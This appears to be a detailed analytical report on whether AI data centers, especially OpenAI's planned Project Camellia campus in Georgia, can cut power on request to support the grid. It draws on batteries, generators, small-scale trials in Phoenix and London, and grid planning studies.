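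A diesel generator can start in about 10 seconds and take over its share of the campus's load within about a minute. Large gas turbines usually take several minutes or longer. Replacing 1,000 MW of grid power with diesel for four hours would take more than 330 generators of 3 MW each and burn around 280,000 gallons of fuel, assuming 70 gallons per MWh.

Air permits may also prevent a campus from running its backup generators when the grid is strained. Federal rules have long let emergency generators run throughout a real blackout but limited their other use to 100 hours a year, mainly for testing and maintenance. Owners generally couldn't use those hours to earn demand response payments. A generator that runs more often needs a different permit and usually better pollution controls. Local rules can be stricter, and noise limits apply too.

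Effingham's county manager, Tim Callanan, said in August that OpenAI plans to use batteries instead of diesel generators on site. Menon doubted that batteries alone would be a practical backup for a facility that needs hundreds of megawatts. The Georgia Tech panel didn't have OpenAI's engineering plans, so we can't tell from either comment what the company will install.

OpenAI told FERC in December 2025 comments that AI data centers could support the grid in an emergency when companies pair them with generation, load flexibility and demand response. This suggests OpenAI was considering other equipment as well as slowing its computers.

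### Why training power swings and inference is hard to pause

During training, each chip works on part of the data and then exchanges results with the others before the next step. The chips compute at the same time, so their power use rises together, then falls while they exchange results or wait for the slowest chip.

These swings have several causes, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI training load fluctuations at gigawatt scale*. Power can spike and dip within milliseconds as the chips process each batch of data, and chips can wait up to a few seconds for other chips. Power can fall to nearly zero for a few milliseconds during a checkpoint. Starting or stopping a run causes an even larger change because tens of thousands of chips can switch on or off together.

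In a synchronized training run, the chips' power use rises and falls together, so their spikes add up, whereas in an office building one computer's spike usually coincides with another's dip and the total hardly changes. Software can hold the power steadier without batteries by giving idle chips pointless calculations, but this wastes electricity.

The swings also make it harder to comply with a power limit. Suppose a training run alternates every second between 400 MW and 800 MW. A utility that measures 15-minute averages would record 600 MW, but the wires and transformers have to carry 800 MW, and each swing affects nearby generators. A contract therefore needs to specify the interval over which the utility will measure the cut.

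Inference has smoother power demand than training because many users send unrelated requests, but it's harder to pause. A training run that loses an hour finishes an hour later, whereas inference requests keep arriving while the computers are running slowly.

Say a group of servers can handle 100 requests a second and users send 90. If a power limit reduces the servers' capacity to 85, the queue grows by five requests every second. After four hours, 72,000 requests are waiting. At night, when users might send only 70 requests a second, the same limit would cause no queue.

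This is a problem for the utility, which is most likely to need a cut on hot summer afternoons, when many people are using AI at work. Cuts may be easier on winter mornings if demand for AI is still rising toward its daytime level. The company could also give shorter answers, switch users to a smaller model or ask them to wait longer, but customers who pay for reliable service may object.

### How to cut 1,000 MW

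Nobody outside the companies knows how OpenAI will divide Project Camellia between training and inference. Suppose the finished campus is using its full 3,200 MW, with 1,100 MW for training, 400 MW for batch work, 1,200 MW for inference, and 500 MW for cooling and other building equipment. Suppose also that pausing a server cuts its power use by 80%.

| Measure | Power affected (MW) | Saving (MW) |
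|---|---|---|
| Pause half of the training | 550 | 440 |
| Lower power limits by 25% for the rest of the training | 550 | 138 |
| Delay three quarters of the batch work | 300 | 240 |
| Send a tenth of the user requests to other campuses | 120 | 96 |
| Reduce cooling as the computers produce less heat | 500 | 86 |
| **Total** | | **1,000** |

Most users wouldn't notice this cut, and OpenAI could maintain it for hours as long as its other campuses had room for the extra requests.

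But the campus probably couldn't make the full cut within a minute. Some training runs would need to save their progress, some user requests would take several minutes to finish, and the cooling equipment would still have heat to remove. In the first minute, OpenAI might save 275 MW by lowering the power limits on all training and another 240 MW by stopping the batch work. Together, that's 515 MW, just over half of the full cut.

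Batteries could supply the missing 485 MW while the slower measures take effect. If those measures took 10 minutes, the batteries would need to deliver at most about 81 MWh. A campus with large backup batteries might already have enough.

How much power a campus can cut depends heavily on its mix of work. If the same campus used 2,000 MW for inference, 500 MW for training and 200 MW for batch work, pausing all of the training and batch work would save only about 610 MW, including the cooling. To reach 1,000 MW, OpenAI would also have to move or refuse roughly a fifth of the campus's user requests. A campus that trains models when it opens could therefore lose much of its flexibility if OpenAI later uses it mainly to serve users. That is quite possible over a 25-year contract.

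OpenAI could instead make the whole cut with batteries. The computers would keep using 3,200 MW, with 2,200 MW from the grid and 1,000 MW from the batteries. Over four hours, the batteries would have to deliver 4,000 MWh, about 50 times as much as in the mixed approach. If one shipping container of batteries stores 4 MWh, the campus would need 1,000 containers, plus extras because batteries lose capacity with age.

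At a hypothetical installed price of $250 per kilowatt-hour, the batteries would cost $1 billion. In the earlier estimate, a four-hour cut lost about $3.7 million of computing, so the batteries would have to prevent about 270 of these losses to pay for themselves. At ten cuts a year, that would take 27 years, slightly longer than the Georgia contract, even before counting interest.

Batteries would be easier to justify if they had other uses. They could also smooth the swings in power demand from training and replace some of the campus's backup generators. A company short of computing capacity might also value an uninterrupted hour of computing at much more than the average revenue from that hour. But if OpenAI only wanted to comply with a few cuts a year, slowing computers and using a small battery for the first minutes would almost certainly be cheaper.

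Software has an even greater advantage over batteries during long cuts. A 10-hour cut would require 10,000 MWh of batteries, while the London cluster followed reduced power limits for up to 10 hours by delaying less important work.

### Why a sudden drop can endanger the grid

Utilities want a campus to cut its power quickly when supply is short, but an unexpected drop in demand makes the grid's frequency rise. Nearby voltage can also rise, because equipment that supports voltage under heavy demand may still be on. If either goes too high, power plants and other equipment can disconnect to prevent damage.

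This risk comes from the equipment that protects data centers. When it detects a disturbance on the grid, many sites automatically switch to backup power and stay disconnected until the grid stabilizes, according to WSJ's *A New Threat to Power Grids* (2026). A single site disconnecting is harmless, but data centers in the same area detect the same disturbance, so many can disconnect at once. WSJ reports that the danger has been greatest in PJM, which has the country's largest concentration of data centers.

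The best-known case happened in Northern Virginia on 10 July 2024. A device that protects against lightning failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line. Automatic switches disconnected the line and repeatedly tried to reconnect it, which caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds.

Each dip lasted less than a tenth of a second. But some data centers had backup systems that counted the dips and treated three within a minute as a sign of an unreliable grid, so they moved the computers to backup power. About 1,500 MW of data center demand dropped off the grid, and some of it couldn't return until workers reconnected it by hand.

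The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which develops reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the incident and found that frequency had risen to 60.047 cycles a second and voltage had peaked at about 7% above normal. Operators had to switch off some of the equipment that supports the voltage. The grid stayed up, but a larger loss could have more serious effects.

If the finished Project Camellia campus disconnected completely, the grid would lose 3,200 MW of demand, more than twice as much as in Virginia. Frequency would rise by about 0.1 cycles a second if the effect grew in proportion to the lost demand. That is probably manageable on such a large grid, but voltage near the campus could be a bigger problem because all the lost demand would be in one place.

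NERC's early response was mostly advice. In September 2025, it issued an alert recommending that utilities study how large loads behave during disturbances and set clearer requirements for connecting them. Utilities had to report back to NERC but didn't have to follow the recommendations. NERC's standards have traditionally applied to utilities, grid operators and power plants, so a utility usually has to impose such requirements on a data center through its connection agreement.

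The most useful requirement is ride-through, meaning that a data center stays connected to the grid during a brief voltage dip. Its batteries can supply the computers for a fraction of a second before the computers automatically return to grid power. The owner might resist because staying connected during a serious fault could damage expensive equipment. A good rule has to specify how deep and how long a dip the site must tolerate, and when it may disconnect.

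A planned cut is much safer than a disconnection because the utility knows when it will happen and can limit its speed. If Project Camellia cut 1,000 MW evenly over one minute, its demand would fall by almost 17 MW a second. Over 10 minutes, it would fall by about 1.7 MW a second, which gives power plants more time to adjust. The fast cut is useful after a power plant fails because it offsets the lost supply, but it's an unnecessary risk for a heat wave that was forecast.

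The controller also has to prevent the two kinds of response from adding together. Suppose the campus is already reducing its demand when lightning causes a voltage dip. If the protection equipment then disconnects the remaining 2,200 MW, demand falls by far more than the utility asked for, and the grid suddenly has too much power.

### Returning to full power

When a campus returns to full power, its demand can briefly rise above the original level, an effect called rebound. Paused training runs restart together, batch jobs catch up on delayed work, and the cooling equipment has to remove the heat that built up during the cut.

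Recharging batteries makes the rebound in demand larger. If the batteries lose 15% of the energy between charging and use, replacing the 4,000 MWh they supply during a four-hour cut takes about 4,700 MWh. Recharging over 10 hours would add 470 MW of demand. With the computers at full power, the campus would draw about 3,670 MW, well above the 3,200 MW that OpenAI is contracting for. OpenAI would have to recharge more slowly or keep some computers slowed down overnight.

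Cold weather leaves even less time to recharge batteries. If demand peaks at 7 a.m. and again at 7 p.m., a battery that supplied power until 11 a.m. has only eight hours before the evening peak. Recharging it in that time would take almost 590 MW, which the utility might not have to spare.

The simplest protection is a contract that limits how demand returns after a cut. In a trial in Phoenix, a cluster took 15 minutes to reduce its power, held the cut for three hours, and returned without exceeding its original demand, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. Project Camellia could do something similar by restarting its six planned buildings one at a time. If each building restored a sixth of the 1,000 MW at 10-minute intervals, demand would rise in steps of about 167 MW. Each building's controller could spread its step over several minutes.

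Several flexible campuses on the same grid would need to resume normal power use at different times. If Georgia Power told three of them to cut 1,000 MW each until 8 p.m., and all three resumed at 8:01, the utility would need 3,000 MW of extra supply within a minute. Each campus would also need to wait for the utility's permission to resume, in case the shortage lasts longer than forecast.

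## What have trials of power cuts at AI data centers shown?

In small trials, software has cut the power use of AI clusters by 25% to 40% on request, while the most important jobs ran at close to full speed. The best-documented clusters drew at most about 200 kW. No public trial has come near the 1,000 MW cut that Georgia Power may ask Project Camellia to make.

### Phoenix, May 2025

Emerald AI ran its first trial in an Oracle data center in Phoenix, on a cluster of 256 NVIDIA A100 chips. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cluster cut its power by 25% for three hours on both 1 May and 3 May. Two local utilities, Arizona Public Service and Salt River Project, helped set the requirements.

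The team tracked each utility's load and timed the cuts to real daily peaks in demand. But the tests took place in early May, and Phoenix usually needs the most power in July or August. There's no sign that either utility was short of supply. In a separate test, the team re-enacted a California emergency from August 2020, and the cluster cut its power by 15% and then by another 10%.

Before the trial, the team sorted the jobs into four classes by how much each could slow down, on average, over three to six hours.

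| Class | Largest permitted loss of speed | Jobs in the trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | Inference |
| Flex 1 | 10% | Inference |
| Flex 2 | 25% | Fine-tuning and some inference |
| Flex 3 | 50% | Training, fine-tuning and some inference |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular use. The team ran 212 jobs across 33 experiments, and every job stayed within its limit.

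These limits allow large slowdowns. A Flex 3 job could stop completely during a three-hour power cut and still lose only 50% of its average speed over six hours. The result therefore shows that the software kept to the agreed limits, but not whether customers would accept them.

Protecting some jobs also means deeper cuts for the rest. In one of the four job mixes, 14 of the cluster's 32 servers ran Flex 0 jobs. If all the servers drew the same power, the other 18 would have to use 44% less to cut the cluster's total by 25%.

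On 1 May, the software paused jobs or gave them fewer chips, without changing the chips' power limits. On 3 May, it lowered the power limits and paused some jobs. Lowering power limits to spread the slowdown across all jobs gave the best average speed, while pausing the most flexible jobs first affected the fewest jobs. An operator with customers would have to choose between slowing many customers' jobs slightly and stopping a few.

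Jobs slowed little when the power limit first dropped, and more as it went lower. At mid-range limits, pretraining, which builds a model from scratch, slowed noticeably more than fine-tuning or inference. Emerald AI most needs to test pretraining for a campus like OpenAI's.

The trial had two weaknesses that matter to utilities. Before the experiments, the team measured how each job responded to power limits, which an operator can't always do with new jobs. The team also measured only the power used by the AI chips, leaving out the other processors, the network and the cooling.

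### London, December 2025

Emerald AI made the trial on the 130 kW London cluster harder by having a scheduler start jobs at random whenever chips became free. The control software had no advance information about these jobs.

Published accounts differ on how many times the cluster had to respond. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* reports more than 200 simulated "grid events". The trial report, by Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, lists 22 events containing more than 200 separate targets. The count of 22 is the better guide to reliability, because targets within the same event are not independent tests.

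Without advance notice, the cluster cut its power use by 30% in 40 seconds and by 40% in about a minute. The trial report also gives times of about 30 and 70 seconds for two cuts without notice, and the slower one would have missed a one-minute deadline.

National Grid and EPRI simulated all of the events, basing many on historical records. One copied a football match in 2021, when British demand jumped by nearly 1 GW within minutes as viewers switched on their kettles. Another imitated a long spell of weak wind. The two organizations sent their instructions remotely, and once sent four within ten hours without warning Emerald AI about their timing or size.

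During the weak-wind test, the cluster cut its power use by 10% for more than ten hours, and the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8% of their normal speed. This was only about a third of the percentage cut that Georgia Power could ask for at full size. Other tests lasted at least two hours, with cuts of up to 40%.

The London trial's report lists only fine-tuning jobs, on models with up to 70 billion parameters. A follow-up paper, *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), also mentions batch inference. Nobody outside the trial was waiting for the jobs' output, and NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* describes even the high-priority jobs as simulated. Since pretraining was more sensitive to power cuts than fine-tuning in Phoenix, the London results probably understate what a company would lose by slowing the training of a new model.

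Steve Smith, National Grid's chief strategy officer, told NVIDIA that the London team went further than earlier US trials by measuring the power used by the other processors and by the computing equipment as a whole. These measurements fix the biggest measurement problem in the Phoenix trial, but they still leave out cooling.

### Moving users' requests, and faster responses

Both trials mostly relied on work that could wait. Williams and colleagues also tested inference for users who expect an immediate answer, using two Oracle clusters, one in Ashburn, Virginia, and one in Chicago. Each cluster had 80 NVIDIA H100 chips and a capacity of 60 kW.

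In a trial during a winter peak for the Virginia utility Dominion Energy, each chip in the Ashburn cluster was limited to 375 watts, a little over half its rated maximum. The cluster took 15 minutes to reach the new limit and stayed there for three hours. Software sent about 10% of the requests to Chicago, where power use rose by 3.1 kW.

In Ashburn, users would have waited about 30 milliseconds longer for the first word of an answer, which nobody would notice. Chicago had a brief delay until more chips came into use. The researchers call the requests "live inference traffic", but a testing program generated them. Real users are less predictable and may all become busier at the same hour.

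The Chicago cluster also had enough spare chips to handle an extra 3 kW of work. In the earlier plan for a 1,000 MW cut at Project Camellia, other campuses would have to handle requests that draw about 96 MW.

Chips can respond far faster than the London cluster did. *GridPilot* (2026) describes a test in which three older NVIDIA V100 chips reached a lower power level 97 milliseconds after a signal from the grid. That is about seven times faster than the strictest European reserve service requires. The chips together would draw less than 1 kW, so the test is weak evidence of how fast a campus could respond. But it suggests that most of London's 40 seconds went to coordinating the jobs and lowering the power in a controlled way.

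In *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical that AI data centers can adjust their power use. They argue that training is a fairly firm industrial load from hour to hour, because thousands of chips run near full power for days or months. They also think operators generally can't delay live inference without breaking their promises to users.

Their account of training describes what happens when nobody intervenes, but the Phoenix and London trials show that an operator can slow training on request. The Virginia test moved inference requests instead of delaying them, which avoids their objection to delays. I'd still count most live inference as firm demand when planning for a regional heat wave.

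### Larger sites and real emergencies

The next, larger project is Aurora, a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia. Digital Realty is building it, and Emerald AI, NVIDIA, EPRI and PJM are partners. In October 2025, the partners expected it to open in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2025). By March 2026, they planned to open it later that year, after a series of pilots had succeeded, Fortune (2026) reported.

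In late August, Aurora was still due "later this year", according to SiliconANGLE's *Data center power startup Emerald AI raises $150M at $1.05B valuation* (2026). Its partners haven't published any results from the site, and there is no public record of a utility asking it to cut power. Dominion, PJM and EPRI will help run the tests. If Aurora used its full 96 MW and made the same proportional cut as Project Camellia, it would free up 30 MW.

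Emerald AI may already have run a trial in California on more than a small cluster. SiliconANGLE reports that a commercial data center there "flexed its entire load" during a period of high demand, but gives no figures. The phrase could mean that the whole site shut down or switched to batteries, or only that the software controlled every server. The trial may be a pilot in Santa Clara, at what the city describes as a multi-megawatt site where NVIDIA runs its own AI work. Meter readings from this event would be more useful than another demonstration on 100 chips.

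Google has the strongest record in real emergencies. During Winter Storm Fern in early 2026, it reduced demand at an Oklahoma data center after the Grand River Dam Authority, a public utility, asked it to. According to *How Google turned its climate program into an AI booster* (Wittenberg, 2026), Google uses methods it first developed in 2020 to move computing to places and times with plenty of renewable energy.

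Unlike the trials in Phoenix and London, this was a real request to a working data center. But Wittenberg doesn't report the size or duration of the cut, or which jobs slowed down, and Google keeps the exact terms of its utility agreements private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the data center delivered what the utility had asked for.

Google's experience may not transfer easily to OpenAI either. Google has many data centers and a wide range of computing work to move between them, but it says it can't offer demand response everywhere. Michael Terrell, its head of advanced energy, told Wittenberg that each arrangement depends on the data centers involved, the utility and the utility's mix of power plants.

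### How far the results carry to Georgia

The 256 chips in Phoenix could draw up to 400 watts each, or about 102 kW in total. With the rest of the servers, the cluster might have drawn 150 to 200 kW. A 25% cut in the chips' maximum power is about 26 kW, and Project Camellia's maximum cut would be around 39,000 times as large. London's deepest cut, at about 52 kW, was only twice the size of the one in Phoenix. Camellia's maximum cut would be about 33 times as large as Aurora's.

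Percentages are a fairer comparison than kilowatts, but it matters what they are percentages of, because Georgia Power will presumably measure the whole campus. In the earlier hypothetical, the 3,200 MW campus used 2,700 MW for computing and 500 MW for cooling and other equipment. The table applies the cuts from the trials to that campus. The Phoenix figure is based on the generous assumption that all the computing equipment there cut its power use by the same percentage as the chips.

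| Trial result | Cut in computing power | Campus saving if cooling stays the same (MW) | Campus saving if cooling falls in proportion (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, more than ten hours | 10% | 270 | 320 |
| Phoenix, three hours | 25% | 675 | 800 |
| London, 40 seconds | 30% | 810 | 960 |
| London, about a minute | 40% | 1,080 | 1,280 |

Only the deepest London cut would reach 1,000 MW. OpenAI would therefore need to make up the difference with batteries or generators, or slow its computers more than the Phoenix team did. Neither is unreasonable, but people who cite the Phoenix trial as proof that a campus can give up a third of its power overstate its results.

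The mix of jobs could matter more than the size of the campus. Emerald AI and the software company Databricks designed the job mixes used in Phoenix, where training and fine-tuning made up 50% to 90% of the work. Mughees and colleagues put a chip's idle power at 20% to 25% of its maximum. At that level, a 31% cut would require pausing about 40% of the computers, even if cooling fell in proportion. But only about a quarter of the computing could wait in the earlier example of a campus that mainly served users.

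Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that some customers won't accept slower computing, so they didn't slow real-time inference. They propose moving such work between sites and offering customers lower prices or more computing in return for flexibility. The Virginia and Chicago test was a first step toward moving real-time inference between sites. Nobody has yet shown how many paying customers would choose a slower class of service, and OpenAI could find out well before 2028 by offering one.

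There is no public test of a utility cutting power to a frontier training run, let alone one that spreads across a gigawatt campus. The biggest training job in the Phoenix trial used 64 chips. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 chips, 250 times as many, and a run at Project Camellia could be far larger.

Power use should be easier to predict at larger sites. One job starting on a cluster of 96 chips can noticeably change the total power, whereas the changes from thousands of separate jobs tend to average out. In the Phoenix trial, the software's predictions of power use had a typical error of 4.5%. The same percentage error on a 3,200 MW campus would be about 145 MW, but with many unrelated jobs the errors would partly cancel.

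They wouldn't cancel out if one job used most of the campus. If the hypothetical campus's 1,100 MW of training were a single run, OpenAI couldn't pause half the chips and let the others continue, as in the earlier plan. It could either pause the entire run, cutting demand by about 880 MW, or save the run's progress and restart it on fewer chips. Emerald AI did the latter with small jobs in Phoenix, but rearranging a run across tens of thousands of chips takes much more preparation. Pausing everything is simpler and would provide most of the 1,000 MW cut, but demand would drop very abruptly unless the software slowed the chips in steps.

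In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led more than 3 GW of data center load to disconnect, according to Mughees and colleagues. This was at least twice the loss in the 2024 incident there. This accident shows that the equipment can shed a huge load quickly. The hard part in Georgia is shedding exactly 1,000 MW, keeping the other 2,200 MW running and bringing the 1,000 MW back on schedule.

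Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius call 130 kW a pilot and expect a 100 MW site to be harder because it brings problems that small clusters don't have, particularly coordinating cooling across thousands of chips. But they argue that the same basic software can control a much larger site. Emerald AI's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, says the technology now runs commercially at full data center scale. The California project may support his claim, but it can't confirm it without the project's size or meter readings.

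The London cluster succeeded in all 22 events, but a trial that short is limited evidence of reliability. If the events were independent, a system that failed about one time in eight would still have roughly a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. Georgia Power would need a much lower failure rate than that before it left a power plant out of its plans. More tests of the same kind would help, but they wouldn't reveal rare failures such as a faulty software update or a manager who refuses to interrupt an urgent training run.

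Most of the evidence comes from companies that benefit if it is convincing. Emerald AI sells the software, and its employees make up 10 of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors and 13 of the London report's 19. NVIDIA supplied the chips in both trials and has invested in Emerald AI. National Grid has also invested, according to S&P Global, so one of the two organizations testing the London cluster had a stake in the company it was testing. By August 2026, investors had put more than $220 million into Emerald AI.

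Emerald AI is unlikely to have picked easy instructions for the trials, because utilities set the technical requirements in Phoenix, and National Grid and EPRI chose the events in London without telling Emerald AI in advance. These precautions didn't cover the choice of jobs, and they don't show whether a company would accept the same slowdowns when its own products were at stake.

I think the measurements are probably sound, because they were checked against rack meters in London and the physics of slowing a chip is well understood. I'm less sure how much of the result would hold on a working campus. Georgia Power could reduce that doubt by running a surprise test on Project Camellia's first phase while OpenAI is training a model it cares about, and by publishing the campus meter readings.

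## How much new generation and transmission could flexible campuses save?

Project Camellia's 1,000 MW cut could spare Georgia Power from building roughly 300 to 1,100 MW of new power plants. The amount depends mostly on how long OpenAI can keep its power use down in freezing weather. The campus would still need about 3,000 MW of capacity or more. Supporters of flexible data centers often cite a far larger figure for the whole US grid, about 100 GW of new load without new plants, but this assumes the data centers can shut down completely.

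### How the Duke study measures unused room

The best-known estimate comes from Norris and colleagues at Duke University. They took nine years of hourly demand, from 2016 to 2024, for 22 grid areas that serve 95% of the country's peak. For each area, they did the following:

1. They found the highest summer demand and the highest winter demand in the record, and assumed the area could serve that much again.
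2. They added a new load that draws the same power in every hour of the year.
3. Whenever total demand rose above the season's record, they cut the new load by the excess.
4. They added up the year's cuts and divided them by the energy the new load would have used at full power, then averaged the result over the nine years.
5. They increased the new load until that average reached a chosen limit, such as 0.25%.

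In the earlier example of a 1,000 MW data center on a grid that peaks at 10,000 MW, this means cutting its demand by 300 MW in an hour when everyone else uses 9,300 MW.

| Share of the new load's yearly energy cut | Room in all 22 areas (GW) | Room in Southern Company's area (GW) | Hours with a cut each year | Average length of a cut (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 | 6.4 | 85 | 1.7 |
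| 0.5% | 98 | 7.7 | 177 | 2.1 |
| 1% | 126 | 9.3 | 366 | 2.5 |

The hours and lengths are averages across the 22 areas. The new load keeps at least half its power in 88% of the hours when it is cut. At the 0.25% limit, the cuts add up to 22 hours' worth of full power, spread over 85 hours.

Southern Company's area includes Georgia Power and its sister companies in Alabama and Mississippi. Project Camellia's 3.2 GW would take half of the 6.4 GW there if the campus could drop to zero. But under the Georgia agreement, Georgia Power can switch off only 1 GW. The study's method works for that 1 GW. The other 2.2 GW keeps running, so it raises the peak and needs new capacity like any other firm load.

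Norris and colleagues warn that their totals aren't an accurate estimate of how much load the grid can take. They left out transmission, so a new load could stay below the region's old peak and still overload a line nearby. They also didn't simulate power plant failures, so an hour when a tenth of the plants have broken down looks the same in their data as any other hour with the same demand.

They argue that they may also have underestimated the room for new load, because utilities keep reserve capacity above their highest past demand. This is a weak argument for adding more load, because those reserves exist largely to cover the plant failures that the study leaves out.

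### What later studies found

Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, tested the idea with a model of 16 US regions that includes power trading between regions and optimizes when batteries discharge. They kept the power plants and batteries of 2024 and put new load wherever it would need the fewest cuts. Up to 10 GW of new load needed no cuts. At 50 GW, the cuts came to less than 0.1% of the new load's yearly energy, and the results at higher levels were also very close to Duke's.

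Some of the cuts are deep enough to be a problem. At 50 GW, no region needed cuts in more than 20 hours of the year or for more than eight hours in a row, but 14 of the 16 regions had at least one hour when the new load had to give up more than 90% of its power. This is compatible with Duke's finding that most cuts are shallow. But a data center that can manage 84 hours of shallow cuts still causes a shortage if it can't make a deep cut in the 85th.

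At 100 GW, the average region needed cuts in 146 hours a year, and in one region a single cut lasted 43 hours.

The planned locations make the problem worse. EPRI, where two of the three researchers work, expects data centers to add 49 GW of peak demand between 2024 and 2030. If companies build where they have announced, about 13 GW of this would be in the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia. In the model, the region would get less than 4 GW. Without new plants, data centers there would face more than 550 hours of cuts a year.

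Johnson and colleagues conclude that the usable room is about half of the 100 GW claimed by the alliance that Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched in September. Even that is an upper limit, because their model leaves out transmission within each region and uses a single year's weather.

Other researchers have asked how many plants flexibility would replace, a question closer to Georgia's situation. Khanal, Roh and colleagues (2026), in *Shift or curtail?*, modeled PJM with data centers whose load was 30% firm, 50% movable to another time or place, and 20% interruptible. Compared with entirely firm data centers, this mix lowered the system's yearly cost by 6% in 2028. Moving work between parts of PJM provided most of the benefit and avoided 4.4 GW of gas and nuclear plants in 2028 and 8.9 GW in 2038.

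Data center demand in the model grows much faster than the plant capacity avoided, from 16.3 GW to 74.8 GW, so each gigawatt of data centers avoids about 0.27 GW of plants in 2028 but only 0.12 GW in 2038. The cheapest case, with all data centers interruptible, lowers costs by 20%, but it is not a useful guide to policy because the model saves that money by switching the data centers off for practically the whole year.

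According to the Nicholas Institute's *Key Takeaways* (2026), a second Duke report, by Ross and Ewing, estimates that flexibility could cut new combined-cycle gas plants, which are large and efficient, by 10% to 50% and save $40 billion to $150 billion over a decade. The low end assumes that data centers avoid only 1% of peak hours. The institute calls the findings illustrative.

Ross and Ewing found that flexibility lowers electricity prices, but Johnson and colleagues found that wholesale energy prices would be 28% higher at 150 GW if the country relied on flexibility than if it built new plants. The results differ mainly because Johnson and colleagues allowed no new plants in their flexible case, so old coal and gas plants had to run more, while Ross and Ewing let utilities keep building. Georgia is much closer to Ross and Ewing's case because Georgia Power is building a great deal.

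### Why transmission is harder to save

The substation and lines next to Project Camellia have to carry 3,200 MW whenever the campus runs at full power, which could be most of the year. Georgia Power therefore can't build them smaller, even if the campus cuts 1,000 MW on a few cold mornings.

Cutting demand can replace equipment that the grid needs only when something else fails. Suppose three lines supply the campus and each can carry 1,100 MW. If one fails, the other two can carry 2,200 MW together. A 3,200 MW campus that always needed full power would require a fourth line, but one that could quickly drop 1,000 MW would not. This works only if the contract lets Georgia Power call for a cut when a line fails, as well as when the whole system is short of power. The campus would also have to cut its demand before the remaining lines overheated, probably within minutes.

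The savings also depend on where the campus is. Power that OpenAI gives up near Savannah can't relieve a shortage around Atlanta if the lines between them are full. Georgia Power's ten-year transmission plan includes about 1,000 miles of new lines, and a 2025 settlement with the Georgia PSC's staff requires regular updates on projects to carry more power from south Georgia to north Georgia. Cutting demand near Savannah may be worth more once those projects are finished.

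Georgia Power's published claim is only about building fewer power plants. A saving on transmission is possible, but nobody outside the companies can estimate it without studying the lines around the campus.

### How planners credit a cut

When a customer promises a 1,000 MW cut, a planner can subtract the full amount from peak demand only if the cut is available in the hours when a shortage is most likely and lasts until the shortage ends.

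A flexible load's capacity credit, which planners call effective load-carrying capability, is the share of its power cut that makes room for firm demand without increasing the risk of shortages. *Resource Adequacy with Large Loads* (Schwartz and Stenclik, 2026) explains how to calculate it. The planner simulates thousands of combinations of weather and plant failures and adjusts the system until it meets a reliability standard, often one day with a shortage every ten years. The planner then adds the flexible load's cuts, with all their limits, which makes shortages rarer. Finally, the planner adds firm demand until the risk returns to the standard. If a 1,000 MW cut makes room for 600 MW of firm demand, its credit is 60%.

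The value of a cut in demand depends partly on how long it lasts. Suppose the grid is 1,000 MW short for six hours and the campus can cut 1,000 MW for only four. The grid would still be 1,000 MW short for the last two hours. OpenAI could instead divide the campus into two groups of buildings and cut their demand one after the other, which would give 500 MW for eight hours. The grid would then be 500 MW short for all six hours.

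GridLab's *Bringing Data Center Flexibility into Resource Adequacy Planning*, a Nevada case study that Schwartz and Stenclik worked on, found that 1 GW of flexibility deferred 600 to 850 MW of new capacity. Each data center had to use its full flexibility for only 1 to 13 hours a year. The savings were worth $300 million to $400 million in today's money.

In *Capacity Credit of Data-Centre Flexibility*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) got much lower results for Britain's expected 2035 power system. They simulated 15 years of weather and tested several ways to provide a 113 MW cut.

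| Method | Capacity credit |
|---|---|
| Delay computing for up to 8 hours | 25% |
| Batteries that last 8 hours | 23% |
| Delay computing for up to 4 hours | 14% |
| Batteries that last 4 hours | 12% |
| Cut power from 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. every winter weekday | 7% |
| Use 10-minute backup batteries, keeping 5 minutes in reserve | 3% |

More than four fifths of this system's unserved energy came during shortages longer than four hours, so computing delayed by four hours often had to restart while power was still scarce. The fixed evening cut delayed over 20 times as much work as the 8-hour option but prevented less than a third as much shortage, because most of its cuts came on evenings when the grid had enough power.

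The gap between Nevada and Britain has several likely causes. Nevada's main risk is hot summer evenings, while a long spell of weak wind can leave Britain short of power for many hours. Ren and colleagues also required every delayed job to finish within hours, and they measured how much energy the grid failed to supply, which gives long shortages more weight than counting the days with shortages does.

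Credit also tends to fall as more flexible customers join. The first few remove the sharpest part of the peak, leaving a lower but longer peak, so later customers have to hold their cuts for more hours. If Georgia Power signs similar agreements with other campuses, it can't give each campus the credit that Project Camellia would earn alone.

Planners should also reduce the credit to account for the chance that a campus fails to respond, as they do for power plant breakdowns. No gigawatt campus has a track record they could use to estimate the size of that reduction.

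### The December 2022 storm as a test

Georgia Power's *2025 IRP*, a summary of the utility's long-term plan, sets a target reserve margin of 26% for winter and 20% for summer. The winter target is higher because extreme cold can push demand far above its usual peak while disabling power plants. Solar panels also produce nothing before dawn, when many homes are turning up the heat.

Both problems occurred together in December 2022, during Winter Storm Elliott. FERC and NERC found that unexpected failures had taken about 90 GW of generation out of service across the eastern grid at the worst point. Frozen equipment and fuel problems, mostly with natural gas, caused more than half of the failures. Utilities in the Southeast cut off a combined 5.4 GW of demand at different times to keep the grid stable.

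Southern Company's utilities avoided rolling blackouts, but the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), just to the north, ordered them for about 2 hours 15 minutes on 23 December and 5 hours 40 minutes on 24 December.

If TVA had been able to cut 1,000 MW at a campus for up to four hours a day, the cut could have lasted through the first blackout. On the second day, it would have ended 1 hour 40 minutes before the blackout did. This assumes that TVA would have started each cut when the blackout began. But a utility calls on flexible customers before it cuts off homes, and it doesn't know how long the shortage will last, so TVA might have used up its four hours on 24 December before the blackouts began.

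To help on both days, batteries would also have had to recharge overnight, while many plants were still out of service.

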